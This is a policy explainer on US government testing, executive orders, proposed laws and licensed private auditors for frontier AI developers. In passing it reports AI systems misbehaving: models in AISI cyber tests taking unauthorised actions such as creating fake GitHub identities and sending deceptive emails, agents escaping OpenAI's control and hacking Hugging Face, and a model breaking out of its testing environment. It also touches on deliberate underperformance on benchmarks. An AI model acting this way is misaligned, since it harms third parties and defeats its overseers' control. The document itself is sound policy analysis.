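CAISI tests frontier models for the US government, and AISI tests them for the British government. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's standards agency. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", but the body is still better known as CAISI. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

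Neither body can force a company to take part, so testing starts with an agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the American centre in August 2024, and it has since renegotiated both agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, bringing the number of developers to five. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements provide for tests before public release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research. By 5 May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

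The company then gives officials access to the model, often with some or all of its safeguards removed. If a chatbot refuses to discuss nerve agents, testers learn that the refusals work, but not what information the model could provide without them. Testing without safeguards shows what someone could do with the model after stealing its weights or getting past the refusals. The agreements also let officials test in classified environments, which keeps secret questions and the model's answers on secure systems.

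The testers then choose a threat to test for. The TRAINS taskforce works on threats including nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military abilities. Evaluators from other agencies can join CAISI's tests and send feedback through the taskforce. Because the tests focus on national security, they would do little to expose a company whose model gives people bad medical advice.

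Elicitation comes next, and it can be hazardous. In July 2026 AISI ran cybersecurity tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It deliberately gave the models internet access and turned off important cyber-safety classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. Both choices make a test more realistic. The models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. AISI traced the actions to a few connected behaviours, and Nolan reports that the institute is now building network controls and real-time monitoring. A government that wants to see a model's full ability has to contain the model as carefully as a developer should.

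Some tests can be scored mechanically. In a hacking test, for example, the tester can hide a file in a practice network and check whether the model retrieves it. Biology and chemistry tests usually need expert judges, or a trial comparing people who use the model with people who use only ordinary sources. Researchers call the difference between the two groups "uplift". The American centre is taking public comments on draft guidance for measuring it until 22 February 2027.

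Another of those documents, NIST AI 800-3, recommends that evaluators use an explicit statistical model when they analyse results. A small example shows why. If an AI model solves 30 of 50 sample tasks, its score on those tasks is exactly 60 percent. As an estimate of its score on all tasks of that kind, 60 percent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, assuming the 50 are a fair sample. Two honest testers could therefore place the AI model on opposite sides of a 65 percent threshold.

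The testers then tell the developer what they found. NIST describes the purpose as "driving voluntary product improvements". A company that learns of a way past its safeguards can fix it before release. If the company does nothing, CAISI cannot block the release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that American vetting "has little influence over real outcomes".

What the public learns from government testing depends on whether the government publishes the results. In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, though officials expected it to keep testing models internally, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), arguing that published research helps American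 companies that build models and benchmarks. The centre's website lists assessments released since mid-June of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and some joint work with AISI, so the Associated Press's November report that the centre had stopped publishing its research is slightly too strong.

Secret tests, like confidential filings, put little outside pressure on companies. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. Most of CAISI's 40 evaluations are not public, so someone choosing an AI supplier can't look up the results the way a car buyer can.

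Moving the tests into government does not make them independent either. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer reported that this was partly because of the White House's hostility to his former employer, Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, lasted a few months. The Associated Press reported that Fall resigned, but a letter from Representative Ro Khanna (2026) cites reports that the White House forced him out too. The head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Developers' wish for good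 results is a known problem, and an administration that wants its country's companies to win may have the same wish.

### The executive order of June 2026

Trump cancelled Biden's reporting rule on his first day back in office. According to CIO Dive, the administration changed its mind about testing after the debut of Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed officials in April 2026. In May, the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that the idea of a conflict between government testing and fast AI development was out of date, and that leadership in AI would require better ways to understand, test and secure models. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

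The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified set of benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarks include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

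Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to the other trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. News reports often describe the period instead as a review before public release. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, which technology executives and some of Trump's advisers thought too long.

The section also states that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A company that declines to take part therefore breaks no rule in the order, and officials can't cite the order as authority to stop a release. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that when many companies join a voluntary scheme, participation tends to become expected, and that those which stay out may face informal pressure. ARI says the administration already regularly prevents releases,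 on criteria it has not specified.

Secret benchmarks prevent developers from training a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on the test questions. But Ropes & Gray points out two drawbacks of secrecy. A developer may not know beforehand whether its model is covered, and outsiders can't comment on the criteria, as the public usually can when federal agencies set standards. The firm also doubts that foreign developers will want to hand models to an American intelligence agency. Some of the distrust comes from within the United States. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge, "where it can be seen and questioned".

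The order also covers fewer risks than the usual argument for government testing. The government's secret knowledge of nuclear and biological weapons is one of the best reasons to involve it, but the order's benchmarks measure only hacking. A model that is excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking could fall below the threshold. CAISI might still examine it under an agreement the developer can leave at any time.

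In May, before the order, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) advised the administration to select developers for review instead of individual models. A system's abilities now depend partly on its scaffolding, the software that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks, and on the computing power it uses while running. A model that stays under a threshold in June may exceed it in September with the same weights and better scaffolding. The White House nonetheless chose to designate individual models.

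### What became of the voluntary framework

The framework was due on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said it had been ready on time but would not tell Axios what it contained or who had seen it, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework, so observers had expected to read it. On 4 August White House staff went through the framework with a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia, and the companies present agreed to it.

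Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on that meeting, who spoke to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and to Nolan. They say the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Several officials share responsibility for the review, and no single agency runs it. The models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them.

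Excluding open models is hard to reconcile with the purpose of testing. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a company has published them, so a test before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones. However, many of the open models that worry the US government are Chinese, and their makers are unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review. American companies that publish weights are divided over the exclusion. Fewer obligations may help them catch up, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

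Officials also asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes technical sense, because test results from an early version may not apply to the one people will use. But by then a company may have used the model internally for months, and 30 days leaves little time to fix a serious fault. The summer's best-known incident, in which agents escaped OpenAI's control and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, involved an unreleased model. According to Axios, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the review would interrupt some internal use, but only shortly before release.

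CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework's text was still unpublished. That month, after more reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a separate voluntary pact. The administration has not explained how it will check that they comply. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton. By early November the White House had formally established it, and Trump had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks. The administration has not announced any resulting change to the testing framework, and since the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the force has changed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to any arrangement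 that rests entirely on "institutional faith". That objection applies equally to a secret government review and a company's unsupported word.

### ARI's plan for compulsory examination

ARI's plan is the most complete proposal for legally requiring examination. It would cover any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The spending threshold would cover a well-funded start-up with no sales, which the state laws put in their tier with lighter requirements. A regulator would review the computing threshold at fixed intervals and eventually, with CAISI's help, replace it with a definition based on what models can do.

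Government examiners would start at once, checking whether each developer follows its published safety framework, which ARI calls compliance, and whether that framework meets minimum federal standards, which ARI calls adequacy. Adequacy matters more because a company with a weak framework could easily comply with it. ARI would always reserve the judgment of adequacy for the government.

Evaluation teams would test models against the federal standards and the danger thresholds in the company's own framework. A separate team would inspect the company's safety practices year-round, much as the Federal Reserve assigns permanent supervisors to the largest banks. ARI wants both because each catches something the other misses. A test can show that a model crossed a threshold and the company did nothing about it, while an inspection can show that the company never ran the test. CAISI's voluntary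 agreements provide for testing but include no comparable right to inspect.

The examiners would cover five kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, offensive hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models that act against their makers' intentions or escape control. They would look at models a company uses only internally as well as those it sells. They would conduct scheduled reviews, and an incident report or a whistleblower could prompt an extra examination.

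If examiners found an imminent danger that neither the standards nor the framework addressed, a senior federal official could halt a model's development, internal use or release, or recall it from service. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. CAISI lacks this power. The deadline would force officials to show a judge their evidence within days. Officials would also be relying heavily on tests whose results can be uncertain, as the margin-of-error example shows.

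ARI starts with government examiners because it sees no healthy market of private ones. As developers, models and risks grow in number, it expects officials to run short of time before expertise. If private verifiers become good enough, they would first work alongside the government and later take over most compliance checks, but the government would always keep a share of examinations in every field. Passing an examination would not give a company legal immunity.

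The biggest obstacle to this plan is the present state of CAISI. ARI asks Congress for dedicated money and hiring powers, perhaps like those of a national laboratory, and for statutory limits on what officials may do. Its plan would end the regime after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Yet the plan would allow the examiners to work in the Commerce Department, where CAISI already is, and court review of emergency orders would not by itself stop a president from replacing the examiners' director. Supporters can fairly answer that a legal duty to examine every covered developer is harder to end quietly than a voluntary programme.

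Even frequent tests could fall behind if AI systems take over more of the research that produces the next model. ARI therefore adds a reporting duty modelled on the quarterly and urgent filings that American companies make for investors. Every quarter, and within four business days of a material change, each developer would report how far it has automated its AI research. The filings would give figures that an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of the AI's output that a human reviews. Developers would also have to show that this review is meaningful, with people able to assess the output as fast as it arrives and step in before the company uses it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on this part of the plan in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, published in October while Clayton's task force was shaping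 the government's relationship with developers.

Companies would write these filings, which would be confidential except for public summaries on safety and oversight. But developers would have to keep the underlying records, and the regulator could send examiners to read them. A company would face penalties for knowingly lying or failing to keep its records, but not for truthfully reporting alarming figures.

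## The case for licensed private auditors

A developer's documents contain what it chose to write, and a government test examines one model at one moment. Supporters of private auditing want outside specialists to read a developer's internal records, question its staff and inspect its systems throughout the year. The government would license these auditors and could take the licence away. American bills call such a firm an independent verification organisation, or IVO. Part of the appeal is that private firms can usually pay specialists more than a federal agency can.

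### Why look at the whole company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should focus on the companies that build frontier models rather than on individual models or their uses. Dean Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House as an AI adviser, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They point out that some serious failures have nothing to do with a model's properties, so even a perfect test of a company's latest model would not reveal them. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so poorly that a foreign adversary steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might also hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish its internal safeguards against such sabotage.

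Models can also be dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable autonomous agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some. Each might pass its own test, but together they could do what neither could alone. Only someone who looks at how the company uses both would see the problem.

Supporters of licensed private auditors compare AI developers to banks, which American law often regulates as institutions, and contrast them with drug makers, which need approval for each product. A pill seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail. A widely used AI system is more like the bank's products, because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it and its safety depends on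 constant monitoring.

Regulating the company also avoids having to define a "new" model in law, which is difficult because developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models. Instead of reporting on each new model, a company could report at fixed intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in anything it is training, storing or running. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn against a law that applies only once a model shows a dangerous property, since developers would then have a reason not to look for one. They would rather have the law apply based on a company's spending, for example $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

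A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below such a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous abilities that spread to many smaller developers.

Their paper supports inspecting companies more than it supports having private firms do the inspecting. They mention independent auditors as one of several options between simple disclosure and the constant supervision of a nuclear power plant, and endorse none of them. Government examiners could also inspect a whole company, as ARI proposes.

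### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would combine company-wide oversight with licensed auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. They had developed it as part of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft released in June that would suspend state laws on model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the July announcement from Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

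The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in a higher tier also have all the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency report with each release; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Safety framework; yearly compliance audit; quarterly summary of internal-use risk; registration |
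| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | A licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

The tiers combine a test of the model with a test of the company, which Ball and Ramakrishnan thought could be a sensible intermediate step. A company has to meet both financial conditions, so one that had spent $20 billion on AI but had no sales would stay in the lowest tier.

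Most of the paperwork would be familiar to a company that already complies with California's SB 53, but the federal version is stricter in several ways. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days, while California leaves their substance to the developer. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. As in New York, developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers would send Commerce quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, and would need its agreement to use a different schedule.

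Developers could redact what they publish on much the same grounds as in California, and also to protect their methods of preventing risk. But they would have to send Commerce the full text, which SB 53 does not require. The rules are less clear for the yearly audit report. One clause has the developer send officials the redacted version, while the general rule on redactions seems to entitle Commerce to the full one.

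In the yearly audit, an outside firm checks only whether a large developer has substantially followed its own framework, however weak that framework is. The firm needs relevant expertise but no licence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result.

An IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough, which ARI would leave to government officials. To get a licence, a firm would submit a plan describing its methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would have deficiencies corrected and who would do the work. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find that every part of the plan was adequate and that the firm was independent of the AI industry. The firm would lose its licence if it strayed seriously from its plan, compromised its independence or let its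 methods become obsolete. It would also lose it if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

The largest developers would have to give their IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including those involved in internal use of models. A developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the IVO's report would describe any material limits on its access. The IVO would send each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for softer wording before officials saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it planned to do, and the IVO would have another seven to give its opinion of the plan. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy. If new information overturned a favourable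 finding, the IVO would have seven days to report the change.

The standard IVOs would apply is hard to use. It accepts a developer's safeguards if the expected benefits of the model outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $300 billion in benefits and might cause a disaster costing $20 trillion. The model passes if the chance of disaster is 1 percent, which makes the expected loss $200 billion, but fails if the chance is 2 percent, which makes it $400 billion. No existing test can reliably tell these two probabilities apart, so two competent auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence. The standard also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous.

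A failing verdict would not by itself stop a model. The bill provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a report 30 days late could cost $30 million. These fines cover refusing access, missing deadlines or misleading officials. They do not clearly cover openly declining to follow an auditor's recommendations, though Commerce could write rules that make some corrections mandatory.

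If an IVO concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days without going to court. After that, the Secretary could suspend it for renewable periods of 90 days, which the company could challenge before a judge. Disobeying a suspension order could cost the company $10 million a day. The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit the informal blocking of releases that ARI attributes to the current administration.

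The bill provides for no government testing. Commerce could demand an extra assessment, for example to check an earlier finding or after an incident, but private assessors would again do the work. Before issuing a longer suspension, officials would have to prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods they had published, yet the bill gives them no right to test the model. It also does not arrange for classified information to be shared with IVOs, so they would lack the government's secret knowledge of weapons.

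The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. Unlike the ban in the Great American AI Act draft, this one has no end date. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the bill since two House committees received it on the day it was introduced. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that one co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September and to add rules on containing models. If the bill has not become law when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

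### Other plans for outside auditors

Illinois's audit duty, which begins in 2028, would cover a different set of companies from the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit. A developer with $200 million in annual revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI over three years would need an auditor under the federal bill but not under Illinois's law, which applies only above $500 million in revenue.

California has begun to regulate the auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that Governor Newsom signed two laws in September. SB 813, which had passed the state Senate by 31 votes to 7, sets standards for IVOs (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026), and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI evaluators. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have required registered auditors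 to keep clients' information confidential, with exceptions for subpoenas, official inquiries by regulators and professional peer review (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1405*, 2025). Under such a rule, an auditor could give a regulator confidential information only when asked.

Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should place evaluators inside the most advanced developers. On 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would do so. Its strongest rules would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, whether or not they have revenue. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign the evaluators. Developers would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and report incidents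 within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. State officials could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

A companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to publish monthly figures on how they divide their computing power between research, risk reduction and serving customers. Newsweek reports that independent verifiers would check the figures. Writing in *RTFB* the day after the bills were introduced, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who supports both, expected AB 1 to need technical corrections and SB 27 to meet "some very good objections". If the FRONTIER Act became law, it would probably override much of AB 1.

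Microsoft published recommendations in December that include government evaluation of advanced models. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, and that *Politico* published on 16 October, suggests that the company prefers private evaluators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises the draft for letting evaluators certify themselves and for never allowing the Commerce Department to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

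Anthropic's draft would also make it harder to stop a model than the FRONTIER Act would. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce can act first and defend itself in court later. Under the draft, the department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and the court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The judge would consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from not blocking it. The draft would also prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

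Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research, but also reads it as a company's attempt to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch". That fear has some basis, since the White House removed a CAISI director partly because he had worked at Anthropic. Requiring a judge's approval would make it harder for officials to use safety as an excuse to punish a company they dislike, but it would also slow them down when the danger is real. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

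### Who pays the auditor

Licensing does not remove the most obvious conflict of interest. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer chooses its own IVO and presumably pays it. An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, even if it never writes anything false. The bill forbids developers from tying the yearly compliance auditor's fee to the result, but leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to Commerce.

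Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, had the same problem. Until about 1970 they sold their ratings to investors, and then they began charging the borrowers. From 1975 American regulators recognised certain agencies and relied on their ratings in financial rules, so borrowers needed a rating from a recognised agency. A bank selling mortgage securities could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous. Official recognition did not make the ratings accurate. Congress's commission on the 2008 financial crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

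IVOs would be harder to judge than rating agencies. Thousands of borrowers repay or default, so a careless agency eventually builds up a bad record. Catastrophes are rare, and there are few frontier developers. Suppose an auditor is careless with five companies for five years, and each company has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in any year. The chance that no disaster happens is 0.99²⁵, or about 78 percent, so the auditor would probably finish with a perfect record. The threat of losing its licence after a failure would rarely matter. Commerce would have to catch bad audits by repeating some of the work, which the bill allows but does not require.

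Financial auditing offers a more encouraging example. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the books of the energy company Enron until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001. The previous year, Andersen had earned $25 million from Enron for its audit and $27 million for other services, together less than 1 percent of the firm's worldwide revenue. Congress responded to the collapse by banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, requiring the partner in charge of an audit to rotate every five years, and creating a public board to inspect auditors' work. The board's inspectors still reported deficiencies in about 40 percent of the 2022 audits they reviewed, though they choose many audits because they look risky. But the board inspects auditors' work every year, while the FRONTIER Act sets no comparable schedule for IVOs and no limit on how long one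 can serve the same developer.

Investors can also sue a financial auditor that misses a fraud, but the FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused it. Some protection is probably necessary, because few firms could survive or insure against a claim for billions of dollars in damage. The bill forbids IVOs from making knowing misrepresentations but sets no fine for it, so the main penalty for a bad audit would be the loss of a licence.

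Changing who hires and pays the auditor may work better than threatening it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested such a change in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their emissions. The experiment favours California's AB 1, which has assigned evaluators, over the FRONTIER Act, which lets the developer choose. However, rechecking probably accounted for part of the improvement, and smoke is much easier to measure than the risk of losing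 control of an AI system.

### Whether there are enough auditors

Private experts can find faults that a developer missed, as METR did when it attacked part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. There may not be enough of them to do such work at every large developer all year round. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators, according to Johnson, but only some of them do this kind of work. Many of the people who know most about frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, so a rule strict enough to stop people from auditing their former colleagues would also exclude some of the best candidates.

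The small number of customers makes this worse. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American companies at the frontier in 2025. If three IVOs shared that market, each would have two or three clients, and losing one could cost it a third or half of its income. Enron provided a far smaller share of Andersen's income. More IVOs would mean more competition but even fewer clients for each, unless they also did other work, which might create its own conflicts of interest.

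The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives seems to have been written with a shortage of IVOs in mind. IVOs could subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for it, and Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on how many IVOs had licences, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were. The largest developers would have a year to hire an IVO after Commerce licensed the first one with room for a client. If the bill became law at the start of 2027 and Commerce issued that licence as soon as its rules were due, those developers could wait until the middle of 2028. If no firm qualified, the duty would never begin. If only one did, the deadline would still apply to every company in the top tier, and Commerce would have to choose between leaving them all with a single auditor and licensing weaker firms.

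## The case for asking little of developers

Disclosure duties, government tests and licensed auditors are all based on the assumption that developers will do too little unless the law makes them do more. Some critics, many of them at free-market think tanks, doubt this and would keep compulsory duties small, though they don't claim that AI is harmless. In May 2026, the White House was considering whether to require government approval for new models. Daniel Lyons (2026) opposed the idea in an essay for AEI that month, *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*. He accepted that models like Anthropic's Mythos pose real risks, but argued that companies and courts would handle them better than officials. Lyons objected mainly to required approval, and AEI's John Bailey supports mandated transparency, so some of these arguments are much weaker against a duty to disclose.

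### What companies do without being told

The critics' best example is Mythos. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not yet release the model to the public, because its own tests had shown Mythos could find and exploit security flaws throughout the digital economy. Instead, it gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, under a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defences. Lyons stresses that no government had to order this. Anthropic knew its model better than any official could, and it had a reputation and a business to lose.

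A mandatory review would not obviously have done better. But one company's caution doesn't mean the next will be careful. Hackers using Mythos could have attacked Anthropic's customers, which gave the company a commercial reason for caution. That reason is weaker when the danger falls mainly on people who aren't its customers, as it would in a pandemic. Anthropic's restraint also protected the public only until another developer released an equally capable model. Outsiders heard about the danger because Anthropic chose to tell them. A company that found the same ability in its model and released it anyway would have had little reason to tell anyone about the ability.

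The restraint applied only to outsiders, since Anthropic deployed the model widely among its own staff. The company also already had a legal duty under SB 53, which had required it since January to follow its published safety framework, although the act doesn't specify when a developer must hold a model back.

Lyons also doubts that officials could certify a model as safe. A drug's chemistry is fixed, so regulators can measure its risks, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters and an almost endless range of inputs. Even developers, who have full access to their models, can't stop them from stating falsehoods, so a government certificate would give false comfort. This is a good argument against declaring any model safe, but a weak one against looking for particular dangers, which is how Anthropic discovered what Mythos could do.

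### Suing after the harm

Where self-restraint fails, Lyons would rely on the courts. Lawsuits would show, case by case, which abilities, uses and design choices injure people, and companies would turn those lessons into industry standards. This may well work for harms that are frequent and limited in size, such as bad financial advice, because victims can sue, the company can pay damages, and its competitors learn from the verdict.

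People can learn from a catastrophe only after it has killed someone, and no company can pay out more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is about to release a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. A $5 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be worthwhile for society, but it would cost the developer more than it saved. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem".

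Liability raises problems for smaller harms too. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Ben Lorica (2026) asks how a court would separate a fault in a model from a mistake by the company that built a product on it, and how insurers could price risks with so little history. Lorica is cautious about new regulation and would rather apply existing law industry by industry, but thinks it isn't enough for developers to assess their own work.

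Courts are also slow. The tobacco settlement came more than four decades after cigarette makers began publicly playing down the danger. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticises even the policy of requiring transparency first and firmer rules later. Its objection is that Anthropic's chief executive, who favours this policy, also expected powerful AI within one or two years. Waiting for verdicts would take longer still. Liability is therefore no substitute for earlier action on catastrophic risk, the main subject of the American frontier laws, though the critics may be right about everyday harms.

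### Protecting the targets

Another reason to ask little of developers is that the effort might do more good elsewhere. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. An attack does less damage in a resilient society because, for example, hospitals have patched their software and laboratories check who is ordering dangerous DNA. These defences help whichever model the attacker uses, including one whose developer is beyond the reach of American law. Project Glasswing was partly a resilience measure, since it gave defenders a head start.

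Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will be limited by how slowly people and organisations change. That would leave some time to build defences. This argument is less reassuring about deliberate attacks, because a hacker with a new tool doesn't have to wait for institutions to adapt.

Supporters of resilience can also favour disclosure. Bommasani was a lead author of the California report that recommended it. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, also counted developer transparency and independent auditing among prudent measures. Defenders need to know which abilities are coming, and developers are usually the first to find out. The case for resilience is therefore a stronger argument against elaborate controls on releasing models than against making companies report what they know.

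### Sheltering the largest companies

Regulation can protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. Large developers can absorb the cost of getting a model approved more easily than start-ups can. A $5 million cost is 1 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only 0.01 percent for one earning $50 billion. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme. Lyons does not doubt Altman's sincerity about safety, but recalls the economist Harold Demsetz's remark that utilities had often sought regulation because of "the inconvenience of competition". Licensing would also make products more alike, since every company would have to meet the same requirements.

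Size thresholds answer most of this objection to disclosure duties. The three state laws impose their heavier duties only on companies with large revenues, so incumbents carry most of the burden and small rivals little or none.

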